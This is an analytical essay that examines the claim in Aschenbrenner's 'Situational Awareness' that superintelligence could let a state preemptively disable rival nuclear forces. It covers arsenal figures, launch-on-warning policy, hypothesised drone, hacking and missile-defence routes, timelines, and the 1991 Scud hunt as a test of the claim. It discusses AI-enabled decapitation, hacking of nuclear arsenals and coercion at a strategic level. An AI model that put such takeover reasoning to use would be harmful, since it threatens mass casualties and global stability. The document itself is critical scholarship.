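# The claim in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that superintelligence could preempt rival nuclear forces

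## The essays and the nuclear forces they discuss

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the AI company OpenAI until that April, published a series of essays online titled *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He forecasts very rapid progress in artificial intelligence and argues that it will decide the balance of power between the United States and China. He also argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than the best humans across cognitive work, would probably allow the state that held it to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent. If this preemption claim is right, the threat of retaliation that has restrained nuclear powers since the Cold War would no longer protect those that fell behind in AI. Aschenbrenner gives the weapons themselves little more than a paragraph, so judging the claim requires some knowledge of the essays and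 more of nuclear forces.

### The author and his argument

According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (The New Atlantis), Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated in 2021 as a nineteen-year-old valedictorian. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and in 2023 joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* (The Decoder), he disputes that account, saying that he shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier pointed out security gaps at the company.

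He also has money at stake. Alongside the essays he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work of a skilled remote worker, including an AI researcher. In June 2024 Axios warned readers, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, that he was "not a disinterested party". The fund grew to $45 billion through borrowing and concentrated bets on memory chips and data centres. In late July 2026 those stocks fell, and he had to sell most of the public portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel. About $10 billion remained, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. He therefore still gains if investors believe that powerful AI is close, which is a fair reason to read his forecasts of AI progress with some suspicion. This matters much less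 for the nuclear passage, because the price of memory chips does not depend on whether submarines can be found, and the forced sale in 2026 is not evidence about missile defence.

The series runs to about 165 pages in five chapters. The first covers progress from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023, to AGI, and the second covers progress from AGI to superintelligence. The third contains four essays on the difficulties along the way: the vast computing clusters, the weak security of the AI laboratories, the control of superhuman systems, and the contest with China. In the fourth, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take over the work in a national project, and the fifth contains short parting thoughts. The nuclear passage is in the essay on China, "The Free World Must Prevail".

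Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines raw computing power with software efficiency. OpenAI's models gained about five orders of magnitude in effective compute between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he expects a comparable gain by 2027. He also expects "unhobbling", which means giving models the tools, memory and time to think that a human worker has. On that trend, he finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. He argues that large numbers of these models could then work on AI itself, causing an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration in progress that would end in superintelligence. Once robots could build and run factories, an industrial explosion would follow, with rapid growth in physical production. A state that used these capabilities for weapons research could make decades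 of military progress in a few years. Aschenbrenner thinks China could compete because it can make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the key algorithms. The outcome would therefore depend on the lead, the time in months or years by which one state's AI is ahead of a rival's. He concludes that "the United States must win", partly for military reasons and partly because a comfortable lead would let it slow down for safety at the critical moment.

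### How a nuclear deterrent works

A state considering a nuclear attack ought to be restrained by the number of weapons its victim could still fire afterwards, which may be far smaller than the number the victim owns in peacetime. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack, and every nuclear-armed state works to keep one. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), call keeping this capability perhaps the most important reason why states continue to modernise their arsenals.

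A counterforce attack targets an adversary's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Most conceivable counterforce attacks would only reduce the adversary's retaliation. A splendid first strike would leave the adversary with no effective retaliation, and the preemption claim requires a strike of this kind. Whether retaliation counts as effective is a political judgement, since somebody in the attacking government must decide how many warheads on its own cities would be tolerable, and for most governments that number is presumably close to zero.

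An attacker would need very high reliability to destroy every weapon in a large force. If it destroys each of *n* weapons with probability *p*, independently of the others, then on average *n*(1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*. Russia has 198 mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a nuclear missile and survive by moving and hiding. An attacker who destroyed each of them with 99 per cent reliability would still leave two on average, and would destroy them all only about one time in seven. A 90 per cent chance of destroying them all would require about 99.95 per cent reliability per launcher. Two surviving launchers of the most common Russian type could fire six warheads in total.

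The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each weapon would be disabled independently of the others. A flaw shared by the whole force would let an attacker disable many weapons at once, and large numbers would then give much less protection. The obvious place to look for such a flaw is command and control, because missiles that survive an attack will not be fired in retaliation if the order never reaches them. Command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications that a state uses to warn its nuclear forces and order them to fire.

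States build backups into their nuclear command systems. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual survey by the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain that President Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to be the only holders of the briefcases that can authorise a launch, and that one of the other two must cosign Putin's order. An attacker would therefore have few people to target. But Russia also keeps a missile unit at Yurya whose rockets carry no warheads, and analysts believe these would transmit launch codes if the ordinary links failed.

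Another answer to a first strike is launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles as soon as an attack is detected, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. Leaders then have minutes to decide and may act on a false alarm. Kristensen and Korda attribute much of the pressure to launch on warning to missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. One such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so a government that waits risks losing a large part of its force to a small part of the enemy's.

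Finally, the larger nuclear powers spread their weapons over several kinds of platform, each of which gives an attacker a different job:

- A silo stays where it is, and satellites photograph it regularly. Its protection is concrete, plus the chance that its missile leaves before the attack arrives. The attacker needs an accurate and powerful warhead for each one, on time.
- A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden in the ocean. The attacker has to find it and then keep hold of it until the moment of attack.
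- A mobile launcher on land is a soft target once located, but the attacker's information goes stale as soon as the vehicle drives away.
- A bomber can take off on warning. On the ground it is very exposed: Ukrainian drones are thought to have destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 strategic bombers in June 2025.

The attacker must also do all these jobs at nearly the same time. Even if a navy could track every enemy submarine, the enemy could launch its silo-based missiles within minutes of the first sinking. An attack that only partly succeeds can also leave very many weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia's submarines alone carry about 704 deployed warheads. The evidence on how hard each kind of weapon is to find differs a good deal between the sea and the land.

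### The forces in 2026

The table below draws on Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The split between Russia's silo-based and mobile missiles comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and those in storage, but not retired ones.

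| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| of which deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Silo launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | none | 198 | 132 |
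| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Perhaps a third of the launchers have a nuclear role, but an attacker could hardly tell which and would have to treat all 300 as targets.

Several of these figures make the defender look stronger than it is. About two American and two Russian submarines are in long-term maintenance at any time and carry no missiles. Russian bombers do not normally have nuclear weapons on board. Most of China's silos are new, and the US Defense Department estimates that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of those in its three new fields, but no public evidence shows that these missiles have nuclear warheads. China keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage, away from the launchers, and the figure of 34 deployed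 warheads is uncertain because it rests partly on private remarks by US officials.

"Situational Awareness" treats China as the rival. China's force appears easier to preempt than Russia's because it has about a seventh as many warheads and only six ballistic missile submarines. But its stockpile grew by some 20 warheads during 2025, and Kristensen and Korda expect it to keep growing over the coming decade. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States, though it lacks the warheads to fill them all.

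### Launch on warning in the three states

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high operational alert, and nearly all of them are American or Russian. Both governments have insisted for decades that they need this alert to avoid losing their missiles to a first strike. Both also require two independent detection methods, such as satellites and ground radar, to confirm an attack before anyone authorises retaliation.

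Russia is the most explicit about when it might use nuclear weapons. Its 2024 deterrence policy lists the conditions, and the first is "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against its territory or its allies, which would allow a response before any warhead landed. Two more conditions bear on the preemption claim. Russia reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border, and to any action against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response. The infrastructure condition is broad enough to cover sabotage, and probably a cyberattack. Kristensen and colleagues caution that outsiders don't know how far the Russian military has changed its plans to match the policy. In any case, Russia can already fire its silo-based and submarine-launched missiles within minutes.

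China's declared policy, by contrast, is never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise it repeated in a white paper of November 2025. The promise does not strictly rule out launch on warning, because a state that fires when it detects incoming missiles can say that the other side attacked first. Since 2022 the US Defense Department has assessed that China is adopting what it calls an "early warning counterstrike" strategy. By the department's account, Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. This account comes from an adversary, and the stored warheads limit how much of China's force could respond that fast today.

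### The end of treaty limits

No treaty now caps any of these forces. The last one, New START, bound only the United States and Russia. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. It expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said at the time that they would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did. The US State Department rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal".

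If Russia changed its mind, it could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent with warheads it already has. Kristensen and colleagues think it could arm the bombers within hours or days, while the submarines could take months and the land-based missiles several years. The treaty's end has also made Russia's deployed warheads harder to count. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and in its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 launchers. All figures published since then are outside estimates based on satellite pictures, official remarks and older data, and the analysts who make them expect to become less confident in them each year.

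## What the essays say superintelligence would do to nuclear forces, and when

Aschenbrenner covers all of these forces in one five-sentence paragraph of "Situational Awareness", headed "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He first writes that "it seems likely" that the advantage from superintelligence would be enough "even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He then sketches ways of doing this in three sentences, and in the last he adds that wholly new technologies might do it too.

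Aschenbrenner's confidence varies within this passage. He uses "would be" in the heading, "seems likely" in the claim itself, and only "could" for each mechanism. In the next paragraph he drops the hedges and writes that "it would simply be no contest". "Seems likely" is the fairest wording to hold him to, because it alone expresses a degree of belief in the whole claim. He gives no probability, but the phrase presumably means better than even odds.

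That next paragraph also shows that he would count a splendid first strike as success. He says that the leading state could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", and contrasts this with the familiar nuclear stand-off in which "we could mutually destroy each other".

### Sensors, drones and interceptors

He starts with detection. Better sensor networks and better analysis of their data "could locate even the quietest current nuclear submarines", and he adds in brackets that the same goes for mobile launchers. The word "current" limits the claim to submarines that already exist, which is reasonable if the contest lasts only a few years, since navies need longer than that to design and build new ones. He doesn't say what kind of sensor or physical signal would reveal a submarine, or what would happen to it once it was found.

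"Situational Awareness" next describes "millions or billions" of mouse-sized drones that would slip behind enemy lines and "surreptitiously locate, sabotage, and decapitate" the nuclear forces. In nuclear strategy, decapitation means killing the leaders who can order a launch, or cutting them off from their weapons. It is the only part of the essay's paragraph that plainly targets command and control.

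The difference between millions and billions of drones matters. A million drones spread evenly over China would come to about one for every ten square kilometres, and a launcher in a forest or a tunnel would have a reasonable chance of escaping them. A billion would come to about a hundred per square kilometre. An attacker would concentrate the drones where launchers are likely to be, but only the larger number amounts to a search of the whole country.

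Much also depends on the drones staying secret. Early-warning satellites and radars detect missiles, so they would not warn a government that drones were disabling its launchers over a period of weeks. But if someone noticed the drones partway through, the government could use the launchers that still worked, and Russia's published policy already allows a nuclear response to such sabotage.

Missile defence works only after an adversary has fired, so strictly speaking it is not preemption. An attacker could use it to intercept missiles that its sensors and drones had missed. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence "dramatically", and cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which, by his figures, Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. The same success rate against Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would let about 18 through,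 enough to cause significant casualties.

He therefore needs a defence much better than the Israeli example, and he proposes using far more interceptors. If there is an industrial explosion, he writes, robot factories could turn out "thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile". Russia's submarines, silos and mobile launchers can hold some 530 long-range missiles, so even one thousand interceptors per missile would mean more than half a million. This is consistent with his request earlier in the essay that the reader imagine millions of interceptors and billions of drones. The mechanism also depends on robots that build factories, a condition he does not explicitly attach to any of the others. Elsewhere in the series he mentions lasers as another possible basis for an impenetrable missile defence.

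Aschenbrenner ends the paragraph with "completely new scientific and technological paradigms", and his one example is "remotely deactivating all the nukes". He proposes no physical means of doing so. He is in effect claiming that his list is a minimum, because a billion superintelligent scientists would surely think of things he has not. That may well be true, but nobody can check it against what is known about submarines or warheads. New inventions could also help the defender. His own examples of future weapons include nuclear arsenals that are orders of magnitude larger, with delivery systems nobody can detect, and a state with those would be harder to disarm than any state today. He seems to accept this for a close race, in which he expects new weapons and defences to "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria".

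### The hacking route

All the mechanisms so far except the last clearly need hardware, and most need it in enormous quantities. Two paragraphs later, Aschenbrenner considers what a state could do with its first superintelligences alone, before deploying them widely. He writes that they would "perhaps" be enough for a decisive advantage, for example through hacking that "could shut down pre-superintelligence militaries". He makes the same suggestion in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, again with a "perhaps".

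He lists two other early weapons besides hacking. Smaller drone swarms could threaten every opposing leader and official, and their families, with instant death, and new biological weapons could spare one population or come with a cure that the attacker withheld. Both are means of coercion. They would not destroy missiles, so they would work only if the people threatened gave in and did not retaliate.

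Hacking is the one early route that could in principle disable nuclear weapons themselves, but the essays are vague about its extent. They describe it crippling "much of" an adversary's military force, not all of it. They also describe superintelligences breaking into "any undefended" military system, but nuclear command systems are among the most heavily defended. The essays never state that hacking would stop nuclear missiles from being fired, so the reader has to infer it from the word "decisive" and from the position of the passage, right after the one on nuclear deterrents.

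### The same claim on a podcast

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates the essays to 4 June 2024. On the same day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview in which Aschenbrenner made the claim far more bluntly than in the essays. He said that a lead of a couple of years could bring an advantage "that even preempts nukes". He said of finding submarines, "You can do that. You can find them." Mosquito-sized drones, he said, would take out the submarines, the mobile launchers and "the other nukes".

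He probably didn't mean to claim that sensors and software can detect the submarines "right now", as the transcript literally reads. The essay treats their detection as something still to be achieved, and the published transcript was edited. The essay doesn't specify what would destroy the submarines, but in the interview he says the drones would. Neither source explains how a mosquito-sized drone would cross an ocean and disable a submarine under water.

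About an hour later he was more careful than he had been in writing. He admitted to "some uncertainty on how easy that decisive advantage will be". He was "pretty confident" of it if a state had superintelligence, two years, and the robots. He called an earlier advantage "a possibility", and mentioned deceiving the opposing generals, new biological weapons, and maybe some way to deactivate enemy nuclear weapons. This was the most exact version of the claim he gave that day, and it is a better guide to his view than his few unqualified statements.

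In the interview, Aschenbrenner also made explicit the link between hacking and nuclear weapons that the essay only implies. While explaining why arms control would fail, he told Patel that superintelligence would be decisive because it would yield either a new weapon of mass destruction or a hacking ability that could "completely deactivate the enemy arsenal". He didn't hedge the claim, but he offered no support for it.

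### American forces and AI clusters as targets

The United States could also be a target. *IV. The Project*, which predicts a government takeover of AI development, lists the threats that superintelligence would first have to counter, including "new classes of stealthy drone swarms" that could carry out a preemptive strike on the American deterrent. Aschenbrenner also expects that by the early 2030s the whole US arsenal will "probably be obsolete" and will need "wholesale replacement". That forecast covers all weapons, not nuclear ones specifically, but it is the closest he comes to dating the end of today's deterrents.

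In a footnote to the essay on China, Aschenbrenner expects a "limited window", just before anyone has these weapons, in which states that are behind will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's AI clusters, the huge data centres on which superintelligence would run. They would have to act before the leader gained "a sufficient physical advantage", for which his examples are impenetrable missile defence and drone swarms. So by his account, superintelligence would arrive some time before the physical means of defeating a nuclear deterrent.

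In that interval, he told Patel, the leading state would have vastly superhuman systems but no robot factories, and a rival could destroy its data centres with a conventional strike. The United States would then have to protect them "with the threat of nuclear retaliation", as it had protected West Berlin around 1960. He called this a terrible option but the only one. He would therefore still be relying on nuclear deterrence to work after superintelligence had arrived. A rival with nuclear weapons could presumably protect its own clusters with the same threat. This fits well with his three conditions but rather badly with the idea that an early superintelligence could disable a rival's forces by hacking.

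Aschenbrenner claims that a leading state would be able to preempt rival nuclear forces, but he does not propose striking first. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety and proliferation. In his plan, the ability to preempt matters mainly because China would know about it and would therefore negotiate. In the interview, he also named maintaining "mutually assured destruction" with North Korea, Russia and China as one of the first tasks of a government project.

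### The dates

Aschenbrenner does not date the preemption claim in the passage where he makes it, so a date has to come from his timetable for AI. He sets out the first step in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, which contains both the sentence "We are on course for AGI by 2027" and a warning that "the error bars are large". Progress could stall, he concedes, if the laboratories ran out of training data and found no way round the shortage. (A scorecard that appeared two years later, also titled *Situational Awareness*, still graded this forecast "Open".)

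For the step from AGI to superintelligence he gives two schedules. On the fast one, AGI in 2027 leads to superintelligence in 2028, because perhaps 100 million automated researchers would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The slower one allows for parts of a researcher's job that resist automation:

- In 2026/27, AI systems that can almost replace an engineer speed up AI research by a factor of 1.5 to 2.
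- In 2027/28, systems that can do more than 90 per cent of a researcher's work speed it up at least threefold, and full automation follows quickly.
- In 2028/29, research runs at ten times the old pace or more, and superintelligence is the result.

*The Project* gives slightly later dates still, with the intelligence explosion under way by 2028/29 and superintelligence "by 2030". The closing essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, puts superintelligence "before the decade is out". There he calls the series his "single most likely scenario", but adds that he has almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

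Disarming a rival would require a lead over it as well as superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner considers two lengths of lead. He writes that a lead of "a couple years" "would mean complete dominance". If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he finds it only "plausible" that a lead of "mere months" "could be decisive".

The longer lead, of two years, would give a state its advantage through weapons research. "Situational Awareness" expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade, so each calendar year would bring at least ten years' worth of progress. A state two years ahead would then have weapons at least twenty years ahead, roughly the advantage that the essay series says decided the Gulf War of 1991. The state would start with the sensors and interceptors it already had, and would need two years of research with superintelligence to open a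 twenty-year gap. On this route, it could preempt rival nuclear forces only about two years after getting superintelligence, when a rival two years behind would get its own.

At the same pace, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress in weapons technology. That would hardly be enough to disarm a nuclear power, so the case for "mere months" has to depend on the gap in AI itself. Aschenbrenner argues that in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The state with the better AI would have to use it at once, before it had time to build much, so hacking is the only mechanism he describes that could plausibly disable missiles in time. Superintelligence would then need to be able to do this almost as soon as it existed.

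The table applies this reasoning to each of his schedules to derive the last two columns. The dates for AGI and superintelligence are his or follow directly from what he writes.

| Schedule | AGI | Superintelligence | Claim due on a lead of months | Claim due on a lead of two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2027 | 2028 | from 2028 | from 2030 |
| Slower | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | from 2028/29 | from 2030/31 |
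| *The Project* | by 2028/29 | by 2030 | by about 2030 | by about 2032 |

The last column agrees with Aschenbrenner's remark that the US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Its dates may be too early, because they assume that robots are ready almost as soon as superintelligence is. Aschenbrenner allows that robots could cause "a few years of delay" while researchers solved the remaining software problems, tested machines in the physical world and built up production. A three-year delay would move the dates to between 2033 and 2035. By then a rival two years behind would have had superintelligence for some time, but the forces he describes as hopelessly outclassed are "pre-superintelligence militaries".

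He is also not confident that the United States will have a two-year lead. In the interview he said it would if the AI laboratories locked down their secrets, but that they probably wouldn't. If China stole the key algorithms, even a lead of months would be in doubt.

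## How the argument runs and which premises it leaves unargued

Even with superintelligence, a state would have to take several more steps to disarm a nuclear rival. Aschenbrenner never lists them, so the table below reconstructs them from "Situational Awareness". "Argued" means that he gives reasons for a premise, and "asserted" means that he states it without giving any.

| | Premise | What the essays offer | Status |
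|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A state builds superintelligence | Two chapters on computing power, algorithms and automated research | Argued |
| 2 | Superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years | Billions of automated scientists, and a comparison with the weapons of the whole 20th century arriving within ten years | Argued, with an analogy |
| 3 | Factories build the results in huge quantities | A sketch of robot labour and growth of tens of per cent a year | Argued in outline |
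| 4 | The state locates every hidden nuclear weapon | A sentence on better sensors, and a mention of drones | Asserted |
| 5 | It disables all of them before the rival can fire | The same mention of drones, and elsewhere hacking | Asserted |
| 6 | It intercepts whatever the rival still fires | Israel's missile defence in April 2024, and far more interceptors | Illustrated by analogy |
| 7 | The rival neither adapts its forces nor strikes first | Nothing in the nuclear passage, and elsewhere warnings that rivals may strike first | Absent |
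| 8 | The leading state trusts the result enough to attack, or to threaten to | Nothing | Absent |

The three premises that Aschenbrenner argues for all concern AI and industry. He stops giving reasons at about the point where he turns to nuclear weapons. The later premises could still be true, but a reader who accepts everything he writes about AI has only a general reason to believe them, which is that a billion superintelligent scientists "will be able to do a lot". Although that reason has some force, it would support almost any military feat equally well, so it can't show that this one is achievable within a lead of a year or two.

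Some routes to preemption would skip steps. A state that could disable every missile by hacking would not need robot factories and might not need to know where the submarines were. Its success would then depend almost entirely on premise 5, and it would have little to fall back on if some missiles still worked.

On the main route, finding, disabling and intercepting don't each have to be perfect, because interceptors can stop some of the warheads that the earlier attack missed. Suppose a rival has *N* warheads. The attacker locates a share *f* of them, disables a share *d* of those, and intercepts a share *i* of the rest when the rival fires them. On average, *N*(1 − *fd*)(1 − *i*) warheads land. If all three shares are 95 per cent, about nine of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads land. If all three are 99 per cent, the average falls to about a third of a warhead, so in most such attacks no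 warheads would land.

This layering helps Aschenbrenner's case a good deal. But the overall success rate in the 99 per cent example is 99.98 per cent, and he gives a rate for only one of the three tasks, missile defence, using Israel's record.

### What the nuclear passage omits

The passage is a few sentences in a long series for general readers, and nobody should expect a technical study. Still, its heading says that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", and several things that bear directly on that are missing:

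- Arsenal sizes. Aschenbrenner writes of taking out "an adversary's nuclear deterrent" as if it were a single object. He gives no number of warheads, submarines or launchers.
- Launch on warning. The stealth of the drones could be an answer to it, but he doesn't present it as one.
- Decoys. Better sensors find more false targets as well as more real ones, unless they can also tell the two apart.
- Command and control designed to survive. "Decapitate" is one verb in a list of things the drones would do, and he doesn't mention the backup systems they would have to defeat.
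- The damage a few survivors could do. He does not say how many warheads could land before the leading state's casualties became significant.
- Any source on submarine detection. Neither the text nor the notes name one. The nuclear planner he does cite is Daniel Ellsberg, formerly of the RAND Corporation, on how much luck it took to get through the Cold War.

The gap on submarines is probably the most serious, because whether a sensor can detect a quiet submarine in the ocean depends partly on physics.

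### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. Its forces at least roughly matched the coalition's in number and had had ample time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three or five times as many troops as a dug-in defender, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost over 3,000.

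Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years. He credits its victory to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors, tank sights and reconnaissance, a difference he says "wasn't godlike or unfathomable". He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give an equally decisive advantage.

The exact count of Iraqi tanks is uncertain, and the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes even the number that the air campaign destroyed as open to dispute. But the losses were extremely lopsided on any reasonable count, and the war is good evidence that a technological lead can bring a quick conventional victory with few losses for the winner.

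The Gulf War is much weaker evidence about disarming a nuclear power than about winning a conventional war. The loss ratio of about a hundred to one compares what the two sides lost and leaves out what the loser still had. Surviving weapons hardly matter in a conventional war, because an army can collapse while it still has plenty of working tanks. But they are almost all that matters when attacking a nuclear power. The coalition could easily absorb the loss of 31 tanks, while 31 nuclear warheads on American cities would be the worst disaster in the country's history.

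Iraq was also an unusually passive opponent. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Operation Desert Storm* that Iraq put up almost no opposition in the air and used few if any electronic countermeasures, so the war "did not rigorously test" the coalition's aircraft and weapons. Part of the margin that Aschenbrenner attributes to technology may therefore have come from Iraq's weak resistance.

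### The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scuds

The coalition's effort to find and destroy Iraq's Scud launchers in the same war is a much closer parallel to what the preemption claim requires. Scuds were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles. Iraq had extended their range, and it fired them at Israel and Saudi Arabia from large vehicles that hid between launches. The coalition had control of the air, six weeks, and the same technological lead that had produced the tank figures.

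Coalition aircraft made about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's missile forces in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the U.S. Air Force survey. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or culverts and overpasses where a launcher might be hiding, and another 30 per cent hit production and support facilities. Aircrews reported only about 215 as attacks on mobile launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties. Most of the difference comes from patrols that looked for launchers, found none and bombed something else.

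Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces on the ground claimed at least nine more. After the war, the survey's analysts found no indisputable proof that aircraft operating on their own had destroyed even one, though they thought the coalition might have destroyed a handful. Iraq probably began the war with around 30 mobile launchers, and at least 19 survived. United Nations inspectors later destroyed ten of these and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. Most of the claimed kills now appear to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on radar or infrared sensors. On 30 January 1991, US commanders showed reporters a cockpit video as proof that they had hit at least three launchers, but the vehicles in it were probably fuel trucks.

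The planners had started with three wrong assumptions. They expected Iraq to fire first from fixed sites, so they sent aircraft against those sites on the opening night, but Iraq never used the sites. They also expected mobile crews to spend hours setting up and to give themselves away by radio and radar. The crews cut their preparation time sharply, mostly avoided transmitting, and could leave within minutes of firing. Finally, the planners expected decoys to cause little trouble. UN inspectors on the ground later found that they could not tell the best Iraqi decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

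Knowing roughly where a launcher was did not help much either. In a trial before the war, code-named Touted Gleam, the Air Force sent strike aircraft at night against a real Scud launcher and gave the crews its precise coordinates. The launcher was still "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat.

The hunt did some good. Iraq fired 33 of its 88 missiles in the first seven days, or 4.7 a day, and then averaged 1.5 a day for the rest of the war. GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department archive on the war, attributes this fall to the intensity of the hunt. The U.S. Air Force analysts thought that plausible but noted that launches partly recovered towards the end.

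A two-thirds reduction in missile fire is useful in a conventional war but would be worth very little against nuclear missiles. On 25 February, after the coalition had hunted Scuds for more than five weeks, one Scud with a conventional warhead hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans, nearly a tenth of the coalition deaths in Aschenbrenner's figures.

The coalition also misjudged how much it had achieved against Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Just before the war, the air planners' target list contained two nuclear sites, and by the end it contained eight. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that five of the eight were destroyed, two were damaged and one was still operational, but by October 1991 UN inspectors had found 21 nuclear facilities.

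Premise 8 is that the leading state would trust the result. A government that believed it had located every enemy launcher could repeatedly check the ones it knew about, but it couldn't learn from those checks whether it had missed any, and it couldn't rehearse the whole attack. Aschenbrenner mostly hopes that a threat would be enough. But then the rival would have to be convinced too, and showing it that its launchers are visible would give it a reason to hide them better.

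### How far a larger gap would help

Aschenbrenner has a good reply to this. He uses the Gulf War to show what a modest lead can do, and he expects superintelligence to produce a much larger one. If a lead of 20 or 30 years was enough to destroy a large army in 100 hours, a lead of a century might be enough to do things the coalition could not. On this view, the coalition failed to catch the Scuds because its 1991 equipment was too limited.

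The 1991 hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers supports Aschenbrenner on some points. U.S. Air Force analysts blamed its failure largely on the aircraft's sensors, and he expects superintelligence to provide better ones. A decoy that fools an observer at 25 yards might not fool a mouse-sized drone that can drive right up to it. The coalition also did less than 1991 technology allowed. Its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had called the Scuds "militarily insignificant" at the outset, and the campaign turned to the mobile launchers only after four days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Patrolling aircraft typically stayed above 15,000 feet. Iraq had probably dispersed much of its mobile force by the end of August 1990, months before the first air strike, and a rival taken by surprise would not have that advantage.

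The Scud hunt removes the Gulf War as support for the preemption claim, though it doesn't refute the claim. If the defence is that superintelligence would open a far larger gap than the one in 1991, the tank losses don't show whether the larger gap would be enough. Settling that requires evidence about submarines, launchers and sensors, which Aschenbrenner doesn't give.

At the rate of progress "Situational Awareness" assumes, a century in a decade, a two-year lead equals at least 20 years of weapons research, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. If the claim is that a lead of one to three years would open a gap of that size, the Scud hunt is a fair test of it, and the coalition failed that test against about 30 launchers. The claim may be only that the outcome would be as one-sided as the Gulf War, with a bigger gap behind it, but that would require faster progress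 or a longer lead.

Progress since 1991 gives a rough check. Today's air forces are more than 30 years ahead of the coalition's, with better sensors, near-instant data links and drones that can search large areas. Even so, Roblin judges in *The Pentagon Learned the Hard Way That Scud Missile Hunting Wasn't Easy* that North Korea's mobile launchers could likely survive the opening days of a war. This is weak evidence, because it is one writer's judgement and North Korea has far more launchers than Iraq had.

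### The arms-control footnote

Aschenbrenner discusses the size of nuclear arsenals once, in a footnote on why a treaty to limit AI would fail. He contrasts stable and unstable arms control, and argues that the agreements of the 1980s were stable because they left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each. On his account, neither superpower could have escaped mutually assured destruction through a crash programme to build warheads, and a rogue state with a few bombs would not have fundamentally threatened either of them.

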